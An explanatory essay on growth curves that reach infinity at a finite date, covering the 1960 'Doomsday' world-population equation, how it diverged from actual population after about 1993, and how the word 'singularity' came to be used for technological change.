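# The singularity as metaphor or forecast, and the responsible use of growth curves that reach infinity at a date

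## How a growth curve can point to a date of infinite growth

Some mathematical models of growth reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In these models a quantity, such as the number of people alive or the output of an economy, grows faster as it gets larger, and it speeds up so strongly that it passes every finite level before that date. In the best-known example, *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted such a curve to estimates of world population and arrived at 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Futurists have borrowed the word "singularity" for a supposed turning point in the history of technology, and some of them attach a year to it, which could be read as a prediction, a figure of speech or a warning.

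### Two laws of growth

Let N stand for the size of the thing that grows, and dN/dt for the amount it gains per unit of time. In exponential growth the gain is proportional to the size:

dN/dt = rN

Dividing both sides by N leaves the percentage growth rate on the left and the constant r on the right, so the growth rate is the same at every size. The doubling time, the time N takes to double, is therefore constant too. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives the example of a country whose output grows at 3% a year. Its output doubles about every 23 years for as long as the law holds. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any given date.

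Now let the gain be proportional to the square of the size:

dN/dt = aN²

Dividing by N gives a growth rate of aN. A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate and adds four times as many people a year.

To solve this equation, divide both sides by N² instead, which gives (1/N²) dN/dt = a. The left side is, apart from its sign, the rate of change of the reciprocal 1/N, so

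d(1/N)/dt = −a

This is the step on which everything else depends, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, sets it out in the same way. The awkward equation for N has become a trivial one for 1/N, which loses the same amount, a, every year. Anything that starts above zero and falls by a constant amount each year hits zero on a date one can calculate. If N has the value N₁ at time zero, then 1/N = 1/N₁ − at, and this reaches zero when t = 1/(aN₁). Call that moment t0, the singularity date. Rewriting the line in terms of t0 gives 1/N = a(t0 − t), and turning it upside down, with K written for 1/a, gives

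N = K/(t0 − t)

In hyperbolic growth, a population N is inversely proportional to τ = t0 − t, the time remaining until a date t0. N doubles when τ halves, and grows tenfold when τ falls to a tenth of its value. As τ approaches zero, N passes every finite number. At t0 the formula divides by zero, and after t0 it gives negative populations.

The growth rate aN equals 1/τ, so under this law the time remaining is the reciprocal of the current growth rate. A quantity growing at 1% a year would reach infinity in 100 years, and one growing at 2% in 50. The table compares the two laws for a quantity that starts at size 1 with a growth rate of 1% a year.

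| Years elapsed | Exponential size | Hyperbolic size | Hyperbolic growth rate | Time to next hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% a year | 50 years |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% a year | 25 years |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 | 4% a year | 12.5 years |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 | 10% a year | 5 years |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 100% a year | 6 months |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | – | – |

For the first 25 years the two sizes stay within 4% of each other, too close to tell apart with rough data, and most of the difference comes at the end.

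The law dN/dt = aN² gives a singularity date only once a starting size is specified, which is why Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, describe this kind of singularity as "movable". Suppose that a disaster halves the quantity in the table at year 50. It falls from 2 to 1, its growth rate falls back to 1%, and the singularity is again 100 years away. The date has moved from year 100 to year 150 with no change in the law of growth.

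### Two plots that fall to zero

A hyperbola is hard to recognise on an ordinary graph. It stays nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply, so it looks like a slow period and a fast one separated by some revolution. *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth of Human Population* (Nielsen, 2016) argues that this division is an illusion, and that plotting 1/N against time, where N is the population, removes it. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, and any departure from it shows as a bend. Exponential growth appears as a curve that flattens out above the axis and never touches it. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) calls this "the method of reciprocal values". Physicists use the same method for quantities that diverge at a phase transition. Yakovenko wrote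 in 2025 that he knew of no such graph in the demographic literature, although Nielsen had been recommending them for years.

The other plot has the doubling time on its vertical axis. N doubles whenever the time remaining, τ, halves, so the next doubling always takes τ/2. The doubling time therefore falls along a straight line that reaches zero at t0, whereas an exponential gives a horizontal line. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) graphs the world economy's doubling time through history, with a doubling time of zero marking the singularity.

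"Zero-point extrapolation" means extending either line to the date at which it reaches zero. The phrase is not an established technical term, but it describes the procedure and makes clear how ordinary it is. One lays a ruler along some falling points and reads off the date where it crosses the axis, without having to plot an infinite value.

Writers calculate the doubling time in different ways. Downey's *The World Population Singularity* fits the curve 300,000/(2100 − t), in millions of people, and gives a doubling time of 1,455 years in year 0. That is 0.693 times the 2,100 years remaining, which is how long a doubling would take if the growth rate of year 0 stayed fixed. On the curve itself, the next doubling takes half the time remaining, or 1,050 years, and the doubling that ended in year 0 took 2,100 years. All three measures fall in a straight line to zero in 2100, so the choice between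 them does not affect the date, but it does change the doubling time quoted for any given year. A hyperbolic fit in Nielsen's *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) has a doubling time of 540 years from AD 1000 and 40 years from AD 2000, in each case half the time left until about 2080. Nielsen rightly warns that projecting such growth forward with one fixed doubling time gives a meaningless answer. Doubling times are informative here only as a series, which shows how they shrink.

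### Infinitely many doublings in 200 years

A toy case shows the same thing without calculus. A quantity of size 1 doubles in 100 years, then doubles again in 50, then in 25, and so on, each doubling taking half as long as the one before. It reaches size 2 in year 100, size 4 in year 150, size 8 in year 175 and size 16 in the middle of year 188. Every interval covers exactly half of the distance that still separates the quantity from year 200. The intervals therefore add up to 200 years and never to more:

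100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200

A quantity that follows the hyperbola N = 200/(200 − t), with t in years, can double any number of times before year 200. After ten doublings, it has grown about a thousandfold and 71 days remain before year 200. After twenty, it has grown about a millionfold and 100 minutes remain.

Alexander's version uses population. The world starts in AD 1 with 100 million people and a doubling time of 1,000 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875, then becomes infinite by about 2000. The early numbers look historically plausible, and only the final stretch is absurd. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells a similar case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that makes computers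 faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now work twice as fast. The third takes half a year, and if the pattern continues, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

Shrinking the doubling time by any fixed fraction each time is enough to produce a date, even if the fraction is smaller than half. If the first doubling took 100 years and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, the intervals would add up to 1,000 years, so the date would be later than with halving but still finite.

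### The general form

The squared law is one member of a family. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote the family as

N = K/τ^k

where the exponent k sets how sharply the curve turns upward. The growth rate is k/τ. To find the doubling time, ask how far τ must fall for N to double: it must fall to 2^(−1/k) of its present value, so the doubling takes

(1 − 2^(−1/k)) τ

With k = 1, the doubling time is half the time remaining, as before. With k = 2 it is 29% of the time remaining, and with k = ½ it is 75%. For every k, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero at t0, but the plot of 1/N is straight only when k = 1.

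Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the underlying law as dN/dt = sN^(1+B), so the growth rate is sN^B and B is 1/k. Any B above zero gives a singularity date, as Johansen and Sornette point out, but a smaller B puts that date further away, because the time remaining is k divided by the present growth rate. For something growing at 1% a year today, that is 100 years if k = 1, 200 years if k = 2, and 10,000 years if k = 100, where the growth rate barely responds to size. Two people who agree on how large something is and how fast it is growing can therefore disagree by centuries about its singularity date, because the exponent has to come from other evidence, usually a fit to the distant past.

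The existence of a date also depends on choosing this family of curves. Growth can be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, and still never reach infinity at any finite time. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek blog post of 2026, jokingly rejects the exponential because "you'd be waiting literally forever" and picks a hyperbola because it reaches infinity at a finite time. As a method, this is backwards, because choosing a hyperbola assumes that there is a date, and the fit only estimates when it is.

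### Why anything would grow like this

A better reason for the choice than wanting a date is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and more ideas allow more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives the standard version in economics. Each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, and that chance does not depend on the size of the population. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so doubling the population makes technology improve twice as fast. Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that population rises until it reaches the limit that technology allows. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to population, so dN/dt = aN². His historical table roughly fits this equation. Between 1700 and 1960, population rose about fivefold,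 from 610 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose about sixfold, from 0.33% to 2% a year.

Economic output can feed on itself in a similar way. Roodman's plain-language essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) describes an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. It reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation triples every input, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology stood still, or improved at a fixed rate however rich the economy was, the growth rate would not keep rising.

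The feedback argument is good evidence that growth rates can rise with size, but weaker evidence for any particular exponent. Kremer also considers a variant in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises as about the two-thirds power of population, or the 0.9 power once capital is included, instead of in direct proportion to population. Starting from a growth rate of 1% a year, the proportional version reaches infinity in 100 years, the two-thirds version in 150 and the 0.9 version in 111. All three describe the same feedback between people and ideas, and they are hard to tell apart using historical data.

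None of these dates can be literally right. Human population, as Yakovenko writes, "cannot become literally infinite", and the same goes for tonnes of steel or hours of work. Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models of AI believes the quantity in them will really reach infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026), a study of robot numbers, uses the hyperbola only as an approximation that holds for weak feedback and breaks down as the singularity approaches. The economist Robert Solow once joked about the difference between a quantity that merely grows without limit and one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". An exponential grows without limit but stays finite at every date, so one can use it for decades without having to consider its distant future. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a particular date. It can fit centuries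 of data well and still give a date for an event that everyone, including the person who fitted it, knows will not happen.

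## The 1960 population equation and its date of 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Its first author, Heinz von Foerster, was an Austrian-American physicist in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, where his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, also worked. He had recently published on the growth of cell populations and was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback. Both interests show in the paper, which treats people much like any population of interacting units and ends with a proposal for regulating their number.

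### Why growth might speed up with numbers

Von Foerster and colleagues begin with an imaginary population in which every member has the same number of offspring a year and the same chance of dying. The difference between the two rates, which they call "productivity", is the percentage growth rate. If it stays fixed, the population grows exponentially.

In a real environment the growth rate depends on how many others are there. Biologists usually assumed that it falls as numbers rise, because more individuals compete for the same food and space. The simplest version is

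growth rate = a₀ − a₁N

which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. Growth slows steadily and stops when N reaches a₀/a₁. The authors accept that this curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

They argue that people are different because people communicate. The argument borrows from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Creatures that cannot communicate are in a contest of many players, where one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as one player with nature as its only opponent. A larger coalition should cope better with hazards and may even improve living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with numbers:

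growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

Multiplying by N gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), whose solution is the hyperbola N = K/τ^k. Kremer reached almost the same equation in 1993 by considering inventions. The 1960 paper offers little direct evidence for its mechanism. It cites the long build-up of societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication, but measures none of them. It calls the dependence on N "weak" and estimates k from the data.

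### Fitting 24 estimates

Their data were 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, which they gathered from reference works such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and *The World Almanac*. They dropped any estimate that looked like a copy of another, so that no figure would count twice. An endnote adds that they left the year 1958 itself out of the calculations. They then used least squares, which picks the values that make the squared deviations between curve and data as small as possible, and obtained

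t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹

k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical (root mean square) deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%.

Since k is so close to 1, the equation is nearly a simple hyperbola, with world population roughly equal to 180 billion divided by the number of years left. The growth rate is 0.99/τ, or about 1.5% a year in 1960, and each additional billion people raises it by about half a percentage point. Doubling the population slightly more than doubles the growth rate, whereas the authors had supposed that the growth rate depended only weakly on population.

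Their graph shows population against time remaining, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The law appears as a straight line with slope −k if t0 is right, but a wrong t0 bends the recent end of the line. Shifting t0 by ten years barely moves an estimate from AD 0, when two thousand years remained, but it moves one from 1950, when 77 years remained, much further. The last century or so of data therefore largely determines the date.

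This good fit is much stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the coalition explanation. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" partly concedes this when it calls the equation an adequate empirical formula even without the reasoning that led to it. The paper also does not test whether a rival curve fits the same 24 estimates less well.

The paper also misstates the doubling time as 0.445τ. Its own formula, (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, gives 0.503τ when k is 0.990. A factor of 0.445 would require a k of about 1.18, which exceeds the fitted value by some twenty times the stated error. The correct doubling time for 1960 is 34 years, but the printed factor gives 30. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also gives a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960, which matches the incorrect factor. The slip does not affect the singularity date or any of the population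 figures that follow from the equation.

The paper also runs the curve backwards, for what it calls "some fun". The curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago. Twelve million years ago, it gives perhaps 15,000 of the fossil apes then in the news, which the paper calls "Abominable Coal Men". It puts a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, 200 billion years ago, though the highest estimate of the universe's age at the time was about 24 billion years. The paper sensibly explains that, so far back, it no longer means anything to assume that members of the population can communicate. The equation therefore has a domain of validity, a range of sizes and dates over which it is reliable. The paper states the early limit openly, but only its jokes and the word "if" in its subtitle hint at a late one.

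### What the authors meant by the date

According to the subtitle, population will approach infinity on 13 November 2026 "if it grows as it has grown" for two thousand years. The word "if" makes this claim a projection, a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held, whether or not they will.

The choice of Friday 13 November was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the science does not support any particular day. hpd's *Der Doomsday findet nicht statt* (2026) offers another guess, that somebody noticed a nearby Friday the 13th on a calendar. The two explanations are compatible. The fitted value, 2026.87, corresponds to a few days in mid-November, with a stated error range from May 2021 to May 2032, and von Foerster's birthday falls on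 a Friday only once in that range, in 2026.

The paper's best-known line is also a joke, but it makes an argument. The paper describes a quarrel between optimists, who trust technology to feed any number of people, and pessimists, who expect resources to run out. It sides with the optimists on food. Population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so people had apparently always found ways to feed themselves, and the paper predicts that this will continue for at least three more generations. It concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". On the fitted curve, population reaches one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the singularity, so growth has to stop even if there is always enough food.

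The authors think deliberate control should stop the growth. They propose a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They care less about the level than about keeping it constant, which requires births to equal deaths. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mention measures that others had suggested, including legislation, heavy taxes on larger families, the loss of tax deductions, and space travel, though they regret that the travellers could not be allowed to return.

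TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) presented the paper this way within weeks. It reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" in the infinity and was using the equation to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls asking von Foerster what the model was for. As Rocha remembers it, von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system will go on behaving as before, and to persuade people to act on population before the planet's limits forced a change. The second aim is plain in the 1960 paper, but the first is harder to find, since the paper emphasizes how steadily the old pattern had held and contains almost nothing on why extrapolation fails in systems that adapt. Von Foerster may have come to see the first aim in the paper only later,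 or he may have had it in mind all along and left it out.

Some sentences read like straight prediction. The authors remark that Napoleon could have calculated the date to within 30 years, then write that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". I suspect this is mostly deadpan humor, but it appears alongside a real error estimate and a serious curve fit.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot most likely meant the curve as a serious description of two thousand years of population growth, and its endpoint as a demonstration that such growth could not continue.

 

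Press coverage soon neglected the condition in the subtitle. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) dropped it from the headline within about two weeks. A year later, in *Future Of The Human Race*, the New Zealand physicist Keay told newspaper readers of a "forecast" of standing room only.

### The letters of 1961

On 24 March 1961 *Science* printed letters about the article from Robertson, Bond and Cronkite, from Hutton, from Howland and from Shinbrot, together with a reply from Von Foerster and colleagues. The exchange filled eleven pages, while the original article had filled five. In June the demographer Ansley Coale added a letter headed *Population Density and Growth*, and Von Foerster and colleagues responded with a reply longer than his letter. In 1962 they published a further note on the difference between projections and forecasts.

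Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the main contributions to the dispute, along with three cartoons by Walt Kelly, the creator of the comic strip *Pogo*. Umpleby, who later took part in the dispute, saw it as a clash between two professions. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, and their projections assumed that population would become stable. The natural scientists also took into account people's ability to communicate and so to enlarge their own resources, and they saw instability in the data. In 1990 Umpleby compared the episode to a scientific revolution of the kind the historian Thomas Kuhn described, with the demographers defending the old theory.

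The disagreement was partly about what counts as an explanation. A demographer who sees growth speeding up wants to know whether births have risen or deaths have fallen, and in which countries, because those causes may not last. The hyperbola includes only the difference between births and deaths, which it ties to total population. It is therefore easy to fit to centuries for which nobody recorded births, but a fall in the birth rate can enter the equation only as an error.

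### Ahead of the curve, then far below it

For thirty years the natural scientists seemed to be right. The table compares the 1960 equation with current United Nations estimates. The equation's values are for 1 January and the UN's are for mid-year, which changes the percentages by about two points at most.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | UN estimate relative to equation | Year in which the equation reaches the UN estimate |
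|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above | 1965 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above | 1981 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above | 1992 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below | 1996 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below | 2000 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below | 2003 |

In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin published a short piece in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" On the figures above, the world had reached 4.1 billion people nearly six years before the equation's date of 1981. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, still held that the increase in world population depended on the square of its size, which is the simple hyperbolic law. Umpleby returned to the comparison in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

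That title was correct, but population's lead over the equation had shrunk. World population reached five billion in 1987, only two or three years earlier than the equation predicted. By 1990, when Umpleby wrote of a scientific revolution, the lead was down to about a year and a half. Checking only whether population was above or below the curve would have given the same reassuring result in 1975, 1987 and 1990, and would have missed the decline.

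Population fell below the curve in about 1993 or 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to the date. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the halfway mark in 1994, with population still ahead of the curve. The gap then grew quickly. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) put the population at 5.8 billion, when the equation gave about 6.3 billion. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, dates the divergence to around 2000. These dates differ mainly because the writers looked for gaps of different sizes. The shortfall reached twice the fit's typical deviation, or 14%, in about 2001.

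The equation's early record deserves a little less praise than it usually gets. Its figure for 1975 was 13% too low, an error nearly twice its typical deviation. MacEachern calls its figures for the 1960s to the 1980s relatively accurate, which they were for a three-parameter curve. But population rose above the curve for some years before the curve caught up and overtook it.

The world's population also fell below the equation's curve long after its growth rate had begun to decline. Shendruk points out that the rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared. A population that starts above the curve can grow more slowly than the curve for decades before falling below it. The equation's growth rate keeps rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and nearly 6% in 2010. No large population grows at 6% a year for long, so a large gap was almost certain once the real rate began to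 fall.

### The date passes

For the start of 2026, the equation gave a population of about 205 billion. The actual population was around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The equation gave that figure for 2004.

The current population already shows that the forecast was wrong. The passing of 13 November alone did not, since the stated error of 5.5 years extends to May 2032. But even if the singularity were at the far end of that range, the equation, with K and k as fitted, would require about 33 billion people to be alive now. The error estimate measured how precisely the data determined the date, assuming the law was right, and could not allow for the law ceasing to apply.

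Cohen complains in the interview with Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the equation but less fair to the paper, which called for cutting the birth rate by about half. Shendruk notes that the world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The authors were wrong to suppose that this would take a worldwide control mechanism. Population still grows, partly because death rates have fallen too, a difficulty they had foreseen.

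*Science* marked the anniversary with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Rocha, who published his reply on 5 November, Birchenall credits the 1960 paper with innovative modelling and early successes, then records its ultimate failure. Rocha objects that this treats a tongue-in-cheek argument as a failed prediction. He writes that von Foerster plainly did not expect a doomsday in 2026 and thought some form of regulation would intervene first.

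Rocha is right about the date. A conditional forecast is not refuted when its condition turns out to be false, and the evidence from 1960 shows that von Foerster expected, or at least hoped, that it would. But this defence covers only the infinite population forecast for 2026. The paper also proposed a law relating the growth rate of human populations to their size, gave its constants with error margins, and offered it as a better guide than the logistic curve. That law implies a population for every year before 2026, and Birchenall can reasonably judge it by those figures. They were within about 13% of the actual population for forty years, but were badly wrong after that.

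Elsewhere the anniversary was more light-hearted. For the Swiss news site watson, Reich (2026), in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen* ("Today the world was supposed to end"), recalculated the formula with UN data, under a headline about why we got away with it. The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna, von Foerster's native city, was about the sense and nonsense of end-of-the-world predictions. The programme for 12 and 13 November included the mathematics of singularities and doomsdays in religion and popular culture, but much of it concerned the opposite worry, that world population will soon peak and start to fall. It also listed "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". The organiser, Victor Yakovenko, had already moved the date to 2030 by refitting the hyperbola in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*.

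## The singularity as a metaphor

The population equation has a singularity in the strict sense, because its formula divides by zero on a date one can calculate. People who speak of "the singularity" in technology usually have no such formula. They have borrowed the word to mean different things. Some mean that a quantity will go to infinity, as in mathematics. Others mean a boundary nobody can see past, as with a black hole. Others mean that the rules we know will stop applying, as when a theory breaks down. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* combines these meanings in one definition, which mentions a graph veering towards infinity, the heart of a black hole and technology accelerating "off the map".

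Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One is infinite progress, which "few, if any" people find plausible. Another is nearly the opposite, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Sandberg complained that, because of the word, people assumed the idea must involve a mathematical infinity and so dismissed it as unphysical.

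### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this subject second-hand, through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His short account does not mention a date, thinking machines or an infinite quantity. It follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

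"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both men knew well. The hyperbola K/(t0 − t) has what mathematicians call a pole, a point where a function goes to infinity. At an essential singularity, a function has no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/x) goes to infinity as x approaches zero from above, but falls to zero as x approaches from below. If von Neumann meant the phrase technically, he was describing a future that could go any way, rather than one that goes to infinity. But the wording is weak evidence of what he meant, because Ulam was paraphrasing, and Ulam (1957) described the first draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as "written in haste" and still uncorrected.

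The memoir also gives Ulam's view that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped how he saw the future, by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, this means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely to follow soon after the war did not happen.

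*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the word "singularity" its modern sense. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, argued that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than ours, through AI, computer networks that "wake up", closer links between people and computers, or biology. Such minds would speed up progress and could create still better minds. He called this a singularity because "our models must be discarded" at that point and a new reality takes over. He added that science-fiction writers, who once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

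Vinge was therefore claiming that the rules would change and foresight would fail, not that anything would become infinite. When the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay in 1998, Vinge agreed in his replies that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He had meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) explains that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, with or without an infinity. A V-shaped graph, for example, has one at its lowest point, where the height is zero but the slope jumps from −1 to +1.

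### A horizon instead of an infinity

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he places the singularity in 2045, when he expects technical progress to be too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape. Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor is "not to a point of infinity", that densities at the horizon are finite, and that seeing past it is difficult rather than impossible.

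This makes "singularity" an odd choice of name. In the standard theory of black holes, the singularity is at the centre, where the calculated density becomes infinite, and the horizon lies some way outside it. Kurzweil used the name of the centre for an idea that matches the horizon. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, compared the two words and preferred "singularity". "Horizon" reminded him of past technological changes, which people had managed to absorb, and he expected a gap more like the one between a chimpanzee and a human. He granted that "horizon" would be the right word for somebody who became more than human along the way.

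Kurzweil also discussed the mathematics with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and there too he doubted that anything would become infinite. Whether it does depends on an assumption about knowledge and computing power. Let W stand for the world's knowledge, and suppose that it accumulates in proportion to the computing power available. If computing power is itself proportional to knowledge, then (in suitable units) dW/dt = W, which is exponential growth and stays finite. If instead each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that computing power equals e^W, then

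dW/dt = e^W

The reciprocal of computing power, e^(−W), now falls by the same amount every year, so computing power is 1/(t0 − t), the same hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to population. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg summarises it, falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The growth rate itself grows exponentially. If it starts at 1% a year and doubles every 50 years, it reaches 4% after a century and about 1,000% after five centuries, but the growing quantity is finite on every date. A hyperbola whose growth rate starts at 1% a year reaches infinity after one century. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter hostile to Kurzweil, confuses hyperbolic with exponential growth. It explains the name "singularity" by a function that has "shot off toward infinity", then identifies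 the function as an exponential trend in technology, which never reaches infinity on any date.

### Infinity, blindness and new rules

These claims are independent, as everyday cases show.

A quantity can become infinite while the same rules still apply and the future remains predictable. If a lighthouse beam sweeps along an endless straight wall, the distance to the spot of light goes to infinity as the beam turns towards parallel with the wall. We can calculate that moment to the second. The lamp turns at a constant speed throughout, and anyone can predict where it will point a minute later.

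Weather forecasters cannot predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now, because small errors in today's measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. Prediction fails here even though the physics stays the same and nothing becomes infinite.

When a pond freezes, the equations for a flowing liquid stop applying to its surface. The rules change, but no temperature or pressure becomes infinite, and anyone who has seen ice before knows what to expect.

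A good argument about one claim may therefore have no bearing on another. Proof that machine intelligence can never be infinite would not affect the argument of Vinge's 1993 essay. Nor would the future be unforeseeable just because computing power was proven to keep growing exponentially, since exponential curves are among the easiest to extend. A singularity need not even involve accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays level. The machines seem hopeless for a long time, because people are bad at telling one low level of intelligence from another. Then machine intelligence passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising, which astonishes people even though progress never sped up.

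### Is the singularity always near?

The best-known attack on the idea is *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay that the technology writer Kevin Kelly published on The Technium and reposted twenty years later.

1. The evidence for a coming singularity consists of charts of technical progress that seem to shoot straight up near their right-hand edge.
2. The progress on these charts is exponential, and has been for as far back as they go.
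3. An exponential curve has the same shape at every point, so it seems to turn vertical at whatever date the chart happens to end.
4. People at any time in history would therefore have seen a singularity just ahead of them, and people a thousand years from now will see one too.

Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. He imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and finding that the singularity was happening then. He also reproduces a series of plots by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve turns vertical 30 years ahead. Extending the plot by ten years makes the part that looked vertical appear almost flat, with a new vertical part after it.

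The third step is correct. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, makes the same point about the "knee" that Kurzweil sees in exponential curves, where they suddenly take off. Exponentials have no knees, and the apparent one moves when the vertical scale changes. For something that doubles every ten years, making the scale a thousand times coarser moves the knee about a century later. A date read off the steepness of an exponential therefore depends on the scale of the graph.

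The second step is the weak one. If growth is hyperbolic, the curve has one special date, and observers in different centuries can agree on it. They can check this with the simple hyperbolic law, under which the time remaining until that date is the reciprocal of the growth rate. The table applies this rule at several dates to a quantity that grows exponentially at 2% a year and to one that follows a hyperbola with its singularity in 2050.

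| Year of estimate | Exponential: growth rate | Singularity date inferred | Hyperbola: growth rate | Singularity date inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 2% | 1900 | 0.5% | 2050 |
| 1950 | 2% | 2000 | 1% | 2050 |
| 2000 | 2% | 2050 | 2% | 2050 |
| 2025 | 2% | 2075 | 4% | 2050 |

The exponential's singularity is always 50 years away, which is Kelly's mirage, while the hyperbola's stays at a fixed date. The history of the growth rate can distinguish the two, but a single estimate cannot, because in 2000 both quantities have the same growth rate and the same inferred date. The shape of the curve doesn't help either, since the last stretch of a hyperbola also seems to shoot up wherever one stops drawing. Kelly's Franklin would have put the singularity in 1800, whereas the Napoleon of the 1960 population paper, using a hyperbola and the records of his day, would have put it within 30 years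 of 2026.

Kelly's argument therefore works against anyone who infers a singularity from exponential growth, which covers much of what he was criticising. It does not apply to the population equation, which fails because actual population growth stopped following it.

### A chart with the wall built in

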